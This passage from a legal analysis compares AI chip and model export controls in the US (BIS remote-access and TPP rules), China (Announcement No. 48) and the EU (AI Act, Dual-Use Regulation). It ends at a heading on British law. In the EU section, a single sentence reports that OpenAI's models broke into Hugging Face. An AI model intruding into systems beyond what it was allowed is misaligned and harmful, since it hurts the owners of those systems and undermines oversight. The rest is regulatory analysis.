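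The decision has no legal force. According to Lawfare, the Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case, but the government settled first and let Bernstein post his work. *Junger v. Daley* (2000) is still good law. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs for his course, and the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court left room for regulation, since a judge may also consider what the code does. The government had meanwhile replaced most of the licensing for published encryption source code with the notification rule, so no appeals court issued a final ruling on whether the old system was constitutional.

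Weights are harder to defend as speech than Bernstein's code was. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, but weights come out of a training process, and nobody can read an argument or idea in them directly. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that weights generally express nothing, and that a limit on sharing them would be aimed at "what they do". Courts have upheld such limits even for source code. In 2001, for example, the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that decrypted DVDs.

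Another essay in Lawfare takes the opposite view, that language models are "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity. A restriction would then face strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test to pass. This seems to go too far, because a file can be made from speech, and can produce more of it, without being anyone's statement. A more modest argument for some protection is that researchers study weights to learn how models work, and publishing them is one way to share a scientific result. A court that accepted this argument might treat weights roughly as the Sixth Circuit treated encryption code, protecting them but allowing a well-justified restriction.

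That uncertainty is a good reason to follow Vagle's advice. The *Bernstein* panel's objections suggest that the protections should be published criteria, a short deadline for the government's decision, and quick access to a judge who can overrule it. These protections would burden the government little if weights turn out not to be speech, and could keep a court from striking down the whole system if weights are speech. The June letter to Anthropic included none of them. BIS could probably defend such a letter more easily if it restricted a hosted commercial service than if it restricted a researcher who wants to publish.

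## Licenses for chips and rented computing power

A developer may need an export license before it has a model to release, because the advanced chips that train and run models are on the Commerce Control List. ECCN 3A090 covers the chips, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. Taiwanese factories make most of these chips, but the chips are still subject to the EAR because BIS claims jurisdiction over many foreign products made with US technology.

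Suppose a Brazilian start-up orders 200 of Nvidia's H100 chips for a data center in São Paulo to train a Portuguese-language model. Since November 19, 2026, shipping those chips has required a license, which the seller applies for. There is no model to assess yet, but the start-up can't begin training until BIS approves the shipment.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS put the rule into force without first asking for public comments, Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. It is taking comments until January 19, 2027. BIS did not write the rule itself, according to its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

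The text uses "Super Intelligence (SI)" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence (AI)". In a footnote, the Bureau of Industry and Security cites Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, and explains that the new term replaces the old one. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is therefore an AI chip, and an "SI model" doesn't have to be smarter than people.

#### Five more countries

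Exporters now need a license to send any number of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The rule also restores older license requirements for three of BIS's country groups, Morrison Foerster notes. Those groups include China, Russia and Gulf states such as Saudi Arabia.

BIS added the five countries because of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sent there may end up with someone else. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system.

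BIS doesn't explain why Brazil is on a list with four Southeast Asian countries. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests that the most likely reason is a data center planned at the port of Pecém for TikTok, whose parent company, ByteDance, is Chinese. That would explain the country-based requirement, because TikTok might qualify for an exemption from the rule's other main requirement, on data centers.

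The new license requirement for the five countries does not apply to chips going to a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. An American laboratory can therefore still equip its own data center in Malaysia without a license. The exclusion depends on reporting by whoever exports or transfers the chips, so the laboratory's contract should require its supplier to report.

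It is less clear whether the exclusion applies if the laboratory rents servers from a Malaysian company. Morrison Foerster describes the exclusion as covering American "ultimate consignees or end users". The Malaysian company receives the chips, so the exclusion would help only if the American laboratory counts as the chips' end user. The laboratory should settle this before it plans a training run around those servers.

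#### Data centers with Chinese customers

The other main requirement, in section 744.24, applies when an exporter knows that chips will go to a data center that provides a "significant" volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. A company headquartered elsewhere also counts if its ultimate parent is in one of those places. The data center itself can be anywhere abroad, though Johnson describes the affected data centers as being in the embargoed countries.

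BIS expects exporters and data centers to check whether anyone in these countries directly or indirectly owns any part of their customers. The license requirement, however, depends on where the customer or its parent company is headquartered. A Chinese fund's 20 percent stake in a Singaporean company should not trigger it, but an exporter that never looked into the stake would struggle to defend itself if the company's real parent turned out to be in Shanghai.

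"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so the limit works out at around 760 chips:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

For Nvidia's faster B200, it is only about 330 chips.

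This limit is low by the standards of frontier training. At 40 percent of their top speed on 16-bit numbers, 760 H100s would take about ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the training threshold in California's SB 53. But BIS wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them, and running them can take far fewer chips. A low limit also makes it harder for a customer to avoid the rule by renting a little capacity in each of many places.

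The rule deals with part of that problem by counting "linked data centers", which share work and copy data as a single system, as one. Ten unconnected data centers could still each rent 700 H100s to the same Chinese company. Each would be under the limit, but the company would find it hard to use all 7,000 chips for one training run. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether BIS would count them together, and whether to keep the computing power for customers from D:5 countries and Macau separate. A cautious operator will also compare the total computing power rented by all these customers with the limit, rather than check each customer separately.

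The data-center requirement does not cover "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. BIS reasons that they don't pose the same threat to national security. But the chips that run these systems can also train language models, so an operator that relies on this exemption needs some way to know what its customer is running, or at least a contract that limits what the customer can run.

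The exemption also leaves the other chip rules in place. A Chinese retailer that buys chips for its own data center in Norway still needs a license, because a separate requirement depends on where the buyer is headquartered.

### Earlier limits that still apply

That headquarters requirement dates from November 2023. It covers advanced chips sent anywhere to a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or to its foreign subsidiary. In January 2025 BIS moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide controls. When BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters could not tell whether the older requirement still applied. Quartz (2026) cites a Reuters report on whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia had used this uncertainty to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

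BIS answered on May 31, 2026 that the headquarters requirement had applied all along, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026). The original rule applied only if the exporter knew who the chips were for, but in its new place in the regulations, the requirement applied even to an exporter that did not know its customer had a Chinese parent. BIS let legitimate data centers that might have received such chips without a license keep using them "until further notice". The November rule describes the requirement as current law.

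Selling chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary needed a license, but renting it the same chips generally did not. BIS had tried to narrow this gap in May 2025 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025). It warned that a license may be necessary for three activities when they support the training of AI models for companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau:

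- sending chips to a data center or cloud provider that will do the training;
- changing the use or user of chips that a provider already has, so that they do the training;
- giving help as a "U.S. person", even through an ordinary service contract.

In each case, the person also had to know that the model was for weapons of mass destruction or for military intelligence. The warning therefore did not cover a cloud company that rented 10,000 chips to a Chinese laboratory for a general-purpose chatbot, unless the company knew, or deliberately avoided learning, that the model had one of those uses. BIS added that it could put a foreign company on the Entity List for such training even if the company had broken no rule.

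Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* points out that the May 2025 documents were not regulations, but they raised the standard of care that BIS expected. *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Wiley, describes companion guidance that advised extra checks on data centers able to run more than 10 megawatts of advanced chips. That threshold now looks like a poor guide to where risk begins. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so a data center could reach the new limit with 760 of the chips and only about one megawatt.

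The rules on weapons and military intelligence behind the policy statement remain in force and apply to any number of chips. They cover an exporter that knows a data center will train a model for Chinese military intelligence, even below 12,000,000 TPP.

Direct sales to China follow a different policy. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved license applications for certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* says applicants had to describe how the buyer would screen remote users and list any intended remote users in countries such as China, Belarus and Cuba.

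Some of the January conditions also applied to models trained on the chips. According to the law firm Fenwick, an applicant had to verify that the buyer would not transfer the models' weights to users BIS did not know about, or give prohibited users remote access to the trained algorithm. BIS used a chip license to restrict both weights and hosted access, including for models that Chinese companies trained in China. It did not have to decide whether giving someone access to a model is an export, because the buyer's promises were conditions of getting the hardware. These conditions are hard to enforce because BIS would have to find out that one Chinese company had copied the weights to another. By then, BIS could refuse future shipments but could not recover the weights.

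### Restricting remote access through the chip

BIS's advisory opinions on cloud computing also treated rented computing capacity as outside the EAR. The November rule narrows the effect of those opinions without overturning them, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

It does this by requiring a license to export the chip. If Nvidia ships H100s to a data center in Norway, that is an ordinary export of a physical item. BIS can require a license for it because the Norwegian company will rent the chips to a Chinese company, just as it can for a machine tool that will make missile parts.

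This is less straightforward when the chips are already in Norway. BIS then relies on the concept of an in-country transfer, which its 2025 policy statement defines as "a change in end use or end user". If a data center starts providing more than the permitted amount of computing power to Chinese companies, it changes the use of its chips and needs a license, even though no hardware has moved and the original sale may have been lawful. The requirement applies to whoever holds the chips at that point, even if they had no part in the original sale, and it still applies if the chips have been built into a foreign-made server.

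BIS's legal position is weakest on data centers that were already serving such customers before the rule came out. They must get a license by February 17, 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, or "face future export restrictions". It is hard to see what they have transferred, since neither the use nor the user has changed. BIS had also long advised that renting out computing power was not subject to its rules. That may be why it threatens to restrict future supplies rather than impose fines. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements contestable. Still, an operator that needs new chips every few years would be unwise to ignore the deadline.

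Even so, BIS has a better legal basis for this rule than it had for the letter about Fable 5. The chips leave the United States, or are subject to the EAR because of the technology used to make them, whereas a person using Fable 5 never received its weights.

A Chinese company can rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering section 744.24, because nobody has exported the chips. An American provider would still need a license to help if it knew that the resulting model was for military intelligence. Restricting such rentals for ordinary commercial training would probably take new legislation, such as the Remote Access Security Act.

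It is also unclear how the rule applies to a developer that sells access to its model rather than to bare servers. The restriction covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power. If a Chinese company buys enough answers from a model hosted in Ireland to use the full capacity of 800 H100s, the developer is arguably providing that computing power indirectly. The better reading may be that the customer is buying a service and can't use the chips for its own purposes. But BIS says it is concerned about running models as well as training them, so developers with large customers of this kind have good reason to raise the question in their comments.

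### Hardware triggers and capability triggers

The chip rules apply based on where hardware goes and who owns the company using it, while review under Executive Order 14409 depends on what a model can do. A project can therefore fall under one and not the other.

A Chinese-owned translation company might want to rent 1,000 H100s from a data center in Norway to train a translation model. The data center would need a license because the chips have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million and a translation model is not a recommender system. The finished model would fall far below the NSA's threshold for cyber capabilities, so it would not be a covered frontier model even if an American company had trained it and offered it for review.

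An American laboratory that trains a closed model in Texas on its own chips needs no chip license, because no chip has left the country and no foreign company has rented one. This holds even if the laboratory finds that the model can break into well-defended computer systems. The review is meant for such a model, but covers it only if the laboratory comes forward and the model passes the NSA's test.

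A hardware trigger lets BIS refuse a license before training starts, and an exporter can count chips without knowing anything about machine learning. A capability test measures the danger more directly, but it can't be run until there is a model to test. By then someone may have stolen the weights, and the developer has already paid for training and wants to launch.

The hardware limit will also become a worse measure of danger unless BIS keeps revising it. As chips get faster, customers will reach 12,000,000 TPP with fewer of them, and more ordinary businesses will need licenses. Better training methods and distillation also let developers build more capable models with less computing power, so more of the projects that worry BIS could fit under the limit. Raising the limit would spare more businesses but let more of those projects through, and lowering it would do the opposite.

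## Exporting models and know-how from China

Chinese laboratories already work under American limits on computing power, and may now also have to report to their own government before publishing a model. This requirement comes from *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement No. 48, which China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology issued on October 16, 2026.

The announcement proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports, and the public could comment until November 15. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register before they export any of the 40, a requirement that was binding from the day of the announcement. The headline of Chan (2026), *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, was therefore right about registration but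 premature about the restrictions, which were still only proposed.

It is not clear whether the ministries have adopted the draft since comments closed. A company should check before relying on the rules for either stage, because adoption would replace registration with licenses.

The catalogue is one of three main lists in Chinese export control, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. One part lists technologies banned from export, and a much longer part lists restricted ones. The catalogue has always covered a varied set of technologies. In July 2025 the ministries added methods of making battery cathodes and removed traditional Chinese architectural techniques, as Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* reports.

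### What the draft would restrict

Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang, sets out the draft's thresholds. The core technology of a large model is restricted if the model meets any one of these tests:

- It took at least 10^26 operations to train.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, or individual weights.
- Its capabilities rank in the world's top ten.

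The compute threshold matches the one in California's SB 53. The parameter test catches some models that the compute test would miss, because many large models use only a fraction of their weights on each token. By the arithmetic BIS used for its own threshold, a model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them per token would have to train on about 330 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations:

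10^26 ÷ (6 × 5 × 10^10) ≈ 3.3 × 10^14

The same model would meet the parameter test however little training it had.

The ranking test is much harder to apply. Yuyuan Tantian's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary on the draft, praises the numerical thresholds because they spare companies from guessing what officials want. But neither the commentary nor Rong identifies the ranking, and models' positions change from month to month. A model could be restricted in March and free to export in June because better models had come out.

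Rong says Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 each have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. Rong expects the draft to have little practical effect on the open models in this group, since it excludes technology already made public through open-sourcing or academic papers. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so Baidu can't use that exclusion.

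The draft would also control exports of models based on their training data, regardless of model size. It would prohibit exports of models trained on "core data", the category in Chinese law most closely tied to national security, and restrict exports of models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category.

The controls probably cover more than finished weights. Rong refers to a large model's "core technology", and Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) uses similar words for models trained on sensitive data. That phrase would naturally include checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) and the code and methods another laboratory would need to repeat the training. A company that wants to send these abroad should check the exact entry or ask the ministries, which have offered to answer such questions.

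The other AI entries include:

- **Agents.** Planning technology is restricted if it can split a task into 20 or more steps with 80 percent accuracy and complete 90 percent of them. Other tests cover systems that coordinate 60 or more agents or choose accurately among at least 200 outside tools. High-performance agents made mainly for critical infrastructure, defense or core government work are prohibited.
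- **Cyber tools.** Technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code is prohibited, and AI-assisted vulnerability discovery is restricted.
- **Chip designs.** The restrictions cover designs for AI processors and memory chips that meet conditions such as a manufacturing process of 14 nanometers or below.
- **Computing clusters.** These entries concern clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, including how the chips exchange data and how training survives a breakdown.

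MOFCOM (2026) told the press on the day of the announcement that the draft does not cover products made with the listed technologies. Under these rules, Huawei could therefore sell a finished AI chip abroad without a license, but would need one to sell the chip's design.

The cyber entries could cause problems for general-purpose models, because a model that is good at finding software flaws can often write code to exploit them too. The draft restricts exports of the first capability and prohibits exports of the second. Liu Hongmei, a lawyer who took part in discussions of the draft, told Yuyuan Tantian that companies will be able to seek licenses for restricted technologies but may not export prohibited ones. If officials treated a general model as malicious-code technology, its developer could not get a license. Officials probably mean purpose-built attack systems, since MOFCOM describes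 AI that autonomously drives the generation of malicious code, but the developer of a very capable model would still want written confirmation.

### Registration now and licenses later

A company judges for itself whether its technology is on the draft list. If it is, Announcement No. 48 requires registration on MOFCOM's online platform before any of these events:

- The company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling a patent.
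- It licenses technology held in China for use abroad.
- The technology's owner or actual controller becomes a foreign entity.
- MOFCOM expressly requires registration in some other case.

The form records who is exporting and receiving the technology, where it is going, what it is for and how much the export is expected to be worth. Exports that had started but not finished by October 16 also need registration. A company can use one form for several technologies only if it is sending them to the same recipient at the same time.

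Registration is closer to the notice that BIS requires for some encryption code than to a license. The announcement does not mention approval or tell companies to wait for a reply, and MOFCOM gives the purpose as learning what companies want to export and guarding against risks. However, MOFCOM can use the last item on the list to cover a transaction that the other items miss, much as BIS can with an is-informed letter.

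The registration rule, as worded, covers everything in the annex, including technologies that the draft would later prohibit. Completing the form does not necessarily allow a company to send these technologies abroad, because other Chinese laws, such as those on data, may forbid the transfer.

Once the revised catalogue takes effect, a company will need a license to export restricted technology. China's regulations on technology trade set out the procedure. The exporter first applies for a letter of intent and may not begin substantive negotiations or sign a contract until it receives one. Officials then check the signed contract before they issue the license. In explaining the draft's solar entries, MOFCOM adds that exporters must show the license when they deal with banks, tax offices and customs.

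Some exports would get automatic licenses, which MOFCOM says would let companies export almost as soon as they file. These include open-sourcing AI technology, equipping a Chinese company's own computing center abroad, having chips manufactured abroad and doing joint research with foreign resources. The favorable treatment of open source fits the Jamestown Foundation's view that because Beijing can't match American hardware, it benefits from releasing models that developers around the world then improve.

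### Which activities are exports

According to MOFCOM, the test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. The table shows how that test and the registration events apply to a company with an unpublished model above one of the thresholds.

| What the company does | Registration now | After the draft takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the weights on a foreign platform | Probably required, as a license for use abroad | Automatic license |
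| Serves foreign users through an API, website or app | No named event fits | Outside the controls |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Required if a foreign entity receives rights to the technology | License, which can be automatic |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Required if the customer receives a license to use the technology | License |
| Sells control of the technology to a foreign buyer | Required | Restricted, according to Rong |
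| Moves engineers abroad | No named event fits | MOFCOM has not addressed it |

China's draft rules would let foreign users keep sending prompts to a restricted Chinese model. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reports that the draft covers deployment abroad but excludes API access. In the US, it is still disputed whether export controls cover this kind of access. The June letter to Anthropic took the opposite approach to China's by restricting use of a hosted model.

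The scope of the exclusion is partly unclear. MOFCOM describes it as applying to "restricted" models, so it gives no assurance about prohibited ones, such as a model trained on core data. MOFCOM also excludes "lightweight" deployment on a user's own device but does not define "lightweight". A small version of a model on a phone presumably qualifies, even though the phone holds a copy of the weights, while a full copy in a bank's data center presumably does not.

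Training abroad is another difficult case. If a Chinese company trains a model in a data center in Malaysia, the finished weights were never in China, so they haven't left it. But the company probably sent its training code, and perhaps an earlier checkpoint, from China. The promise of automatic licenses for companies' own computing centers abroad suggests that officials count such transfers as exports. MOFCOM has made no similar promise about rented centers, although it says that automatic licensing can apply where the risk is "relatively controllable".

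#### Moving people and companies abroad

An engineer who moves to Singapore takes know-how along, but moving staff is not one of the named events. The company would have to register if it also licensed its technology to a new Singaporean affiliate, or if a foreign entity took control of the technology. MOFCOM's general test could cover know-how that exists only in an engineer's head, since the knowledge has moved from China to another country. Such a control would be hard to enforce, and companies would have difficulty reporting everything an employee remembers.

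The case of Manus, a Chinese-developed AI agent, shows that Beijing already had other ways to deal with such moves. The company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and Meta agreed that December to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion, by Rong's account. Chinese authorities began investigating within two weeks. In April 2026 the office that reviews foreign investments for security risks prohibited the purchase, and in August Manus announced that the deal was off.

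Rong thinks the Manus case did much to bring about the new export controls. This is plausible because the registration rules specifically cover a change to a foreign controller. But officials stopped the sale through investment review, not the export catalogue. Rong also says the State Council's outbound investment rules, in force since July 1, 2026, are the ones that deal with a company's people and shares. A founder planning to relocate would need to check those rules even if Announcement No. 48 doesn't apply.

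### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the publication of new weights

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, 19 days after registration began. The company had to register only if the model met one of the thresholds and publication was one of the listed events.

The size of the earlier Kimi K3 suggests that K3.1 Pro could meet the parameter test, and a high enough ranking would also be enough. The exclusion for public technology would not have covered the new weights, because it applies only to technology already in the public domain and the weights were not public until Moonshot posted them. US law has the same gap before publication. Moonshot could argue that any techniques it reused from Kimi K3 were already public.

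Publication is harder to place on the list. An open license lets people abroad use technology from China, so it seems to be a license for use abroad. But the form's questions about the recipient, destination and price make little sense for a file that anyone can download.

DeepSeek and MiniMax provide the best evidence of how officials treat publication. On October 22, Yuyuan Tantian reported that both companies had registered and then completed open-sourcing and overseas licensing. The account is affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, as ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes, so it is probably well informed about the procedure but has an interest in making the rules look easy. The report doesn't name the models or say which activity required registration. The companies may have registered because of separate licensing deals, in which case their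 example would reveal less about publication.

Another Chinese laboratory, Z.ai, released downloadable model weights around the same time, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

The report about DeepSeek and MiniMax was published before Moonshot released its weights, so it can't show whether Moonshot registered. If K3.1 Pro was covered, Moonshot should have filed the form before November 4, but the announcement did not require it to wait for permission. The date also doesn't show that Moonshot was hurrying to publish before the draft took effect. Moonshot would have had little reason to hurry, because licenses for open-sourcing would be automatic under the draft.

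### Filing before a launch inside China

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, clears models for launch at home, a separate process from export registration. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator if it offers the mainland public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. The measures do not apply to a model that a company uses internally or offers only to foreigners.

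According to China.com's *第一线DYXnet AI 安全方案* (2026), the regulator opened a combined filing system on November 9, 2026 for generative AI, algorithms and "deep synthesis", which includes realistic fake images and voices. The system may reduce paperwork for a company whose service falls into several of these categories, but it is separate from MOFCOM's export platform.

The domestic filing is meant to control how AI services affect the public in China, largely through the content they produce, while the export rules govern who abroad obtains the technology. A company that licenses a very large closed model to a Saudi bank without offering it in China may need only the export procedure. One that launches a small chatbot in Shanghai may need only the domestic filing. A company that offers a large model to the Chinese public and also publishes its weights may need both.

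MOFCOM presents the export controls as a way to keep AI safe and under human control, and denies that they target any country. AsiaOne links them to competition with Washington. A Yuyuan Tantian commentary gives that view some support, saying the system will help China compete globally in technology and give it more say over international rules. It also calls China's standards nondiscriminatory, which is hard to reconcile with MOFCOM's promise of more help with exports needed for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization.

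The domestic filing could become more like a safety review of frontier models. Compliance Week predicts that China would begin with controlled testing by agencies and trusted institutions, then allow access through monitored APIs, with real-name registration and logging written into the filing. A weaker consumer version would come later. The early stages would resemble the trusted-partner stage in Executive Order 14409.

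Compliance Week predicts that open weights will be the hardest decision, because nobody can withdraw them once they are published and because releasing them is China's most successful way of spreading its models abroad. The draft export rules would do little to stop a release if officials licensed it automatically. The domestic rules might not stop it either, since a company that only posts a file of weights may not count as offering a service to the public.

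## Releasing in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union also has separate laws for releasing and exporting models. The AI Act governs releases. Unlike the American review, it is binding, and it covers American and Chinese developers that offer models in Europe. The export law, the Dual-Use Regulation, covers only what leaves the EU. Britain has an export law derived from the EU's but no law on releasing advanced models.

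### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model that took less computing power to train.

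Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. A company that reserves enough chips for a training run far above the threshold knows before the run starts that it must notify, so the deadline can pass months before launch. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument.

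Article 55 requires the provider to test the model, including by attacking its safeguards, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Open-weight developers are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, but not if their models have systemic risk. Article 55 therefore applies equally to providers of open and closed models with systemic risk, including open models that the American framework reportedly leaves out.

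Providers can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which has a chapter on safety and security. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, shows what the chapter involves. A developer always assesses four risks: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, loss of human control, and large-scale manipulation. Of these, the NSA's threshold covers only cyberattacks.

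Developers also set their own danger levels, whereas the NSA sets the American one in secret. In METR's example for cyberattacks, a model reaches the danger level if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. Before training such a model, the developer would have to secure its weights against most malicious attackers. The developer would also have to check the identity of outside users who want the advanced hacking abilities. METR notes that the Code doesn't prescribe these particular levels or measures.

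The developer does a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market. For its most capable models, it repeats the assessment at least every six months, with some exceptions. The Code's security commitments do not cover a model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model. The former US list entry for weights had a similar exemption for closed models that were less capable than open ones.

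### Reports and enforcement

These rules do not require developers to get approval before release. Signatories of the Code write a Model Report on the risks they found and their reasons for releasing the model, and give it to the Commission's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, so the office may first read about the final risk assessment on launch day. Signatories can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if they provide an interim one and the office considers them to be acting in good faith.

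The Commission has more power after a model is launched. The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine providers until August 2, 2026, as Soares explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office can now request information or access to a model, require a provider to reduce a risk, and request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

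Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that refuses these requests. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for companies with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3 percent of that turnover. But the Commission must hear the provider before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine. The June letter to Anthropic came with no comparable protections.

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) states that the Commission can evaluate models before release. This is probably right, since developers' duties begin during training, but developers don't have to wait for an evaluation before launching a model.

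The AI Office says it prefers to settle problems through technical talks with providers. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). Critics had called the office too passive. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face (Gao, 2026, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

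The AI Omnibus, which amends the Act, took effect on July 27, 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not delay the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the law also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own model. National authorities keep control in some areas, including policing, border management and finance, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

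Keeping a model in-house doesn't necessarily exempt a developer from the Act, as Andrš warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026). The Act's preamble excludes models used purely internally, but only if that use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. A laboratory that relies on an unreleased model to run a service it sells in Europe would have trouble meeting the first condition.

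### The Dual-Use Regulation

The EU's export law, Regulation 2021/821, covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. It defines exporting to include sending software or technology electronically outside the EU's customs territory, and "making available in an electronic form" such items to people there. A French laboratory therefore exports its weights if it copies them to Singapore, or if it keeps them in Paris and lets a partner in Singapore download them. Showing them to a Brazilian engineer in Paris is not an export, because the definition depends on where the recipient is.

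The phrase "making available" gives European authorities a better textual argument than BIS has for controlling hosted access. They could argue that a company makes its software available when it lets people abroad use it. The more natural reading is that the recipient must be able to get the software itself, which someone who only sends prompts cannot do. Which reading is correct makes little practical difference for most models, because exporting an unlisted item usually needs no license.

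Annex I of the Regulation is the common list of items that need a license to leave the EU. The latest version took effect on November 20, 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that it adds some advanced computing chips. AEB's *Check your material master*, a summary from a trade software company, also lists chipmaking equipment, special materials and information-security libraries among the additions, but no model weights. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* reports that the 2025 update was the first to include items that the international regimes had not agreed on, but these were for technologies such as quantum computing and chipmaking. Weights therefore appear to have no entry of their own. But the list includes the same international entries on intrusion software as the US list, which could cover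 a model built specifically to produce attack tools.

The Commission updates this list, but national authorities issue the licenses and can add their own items. *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Lester, 2026) describes lists from Spain, the Netherlands and Finland. Finland's covers chips such as GPUs and TPUs, as well as related computers and technology. Another member state can use Finland's list to require a license for an export from its own territory, so an exporter in Germany can't rely on the EU and German lists alone.

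#### Unlisted items

Article 4, the main catch-all clause, requires a license for an unlisted item if a national authority informs the exporter that the item may be for weapons of mass destruction, for a military end use in a country under an arms embargo, or for parts of illegally exported military equipment. An exporter that already knows of such a use must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require a license.

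This resembles an is-informed letter, but a European authority would struggle to copy the one Anthropic received. "Military end-use" in the Regulation mainly means putting an item into military equipment or using it to develop, make or maintain such equipment. A foreign intelligence service that uses a model to find software flaws may be doing neither. Whether the military clause covers China is also debatable, because the EU's arms embargo on China comes from a 1989 political declaration, while the Regulation's definition of an arms embargo refers to more formal decisions.

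Article 5 separately covers unlisted cyber-surveillance items that may be intended for repression or serious human rights violations. The items must be "specially designed" for covert surveillance, so the article is unlikely to cover a general-purpose model, but it could cover a version adapted to analyze intercepted messages.

The Regulation's public-domain note takes published weights off the EU control list, but Article 4 applies to unlisted items. EU law is therefore less clear than US law that publishing weights ends the authorities' power over them. In practice, when a company posts a file for everyone, there is no particular customer for an authority to warn it about.

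The European Commission is now evaluating the whole Regulation. Its public consultation, described in *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence*, ran from July 23 to October 15, 2026. The evaluation would be a good time to decide whether weights need an entry, or whether "making available" includes hosted access.

### British law

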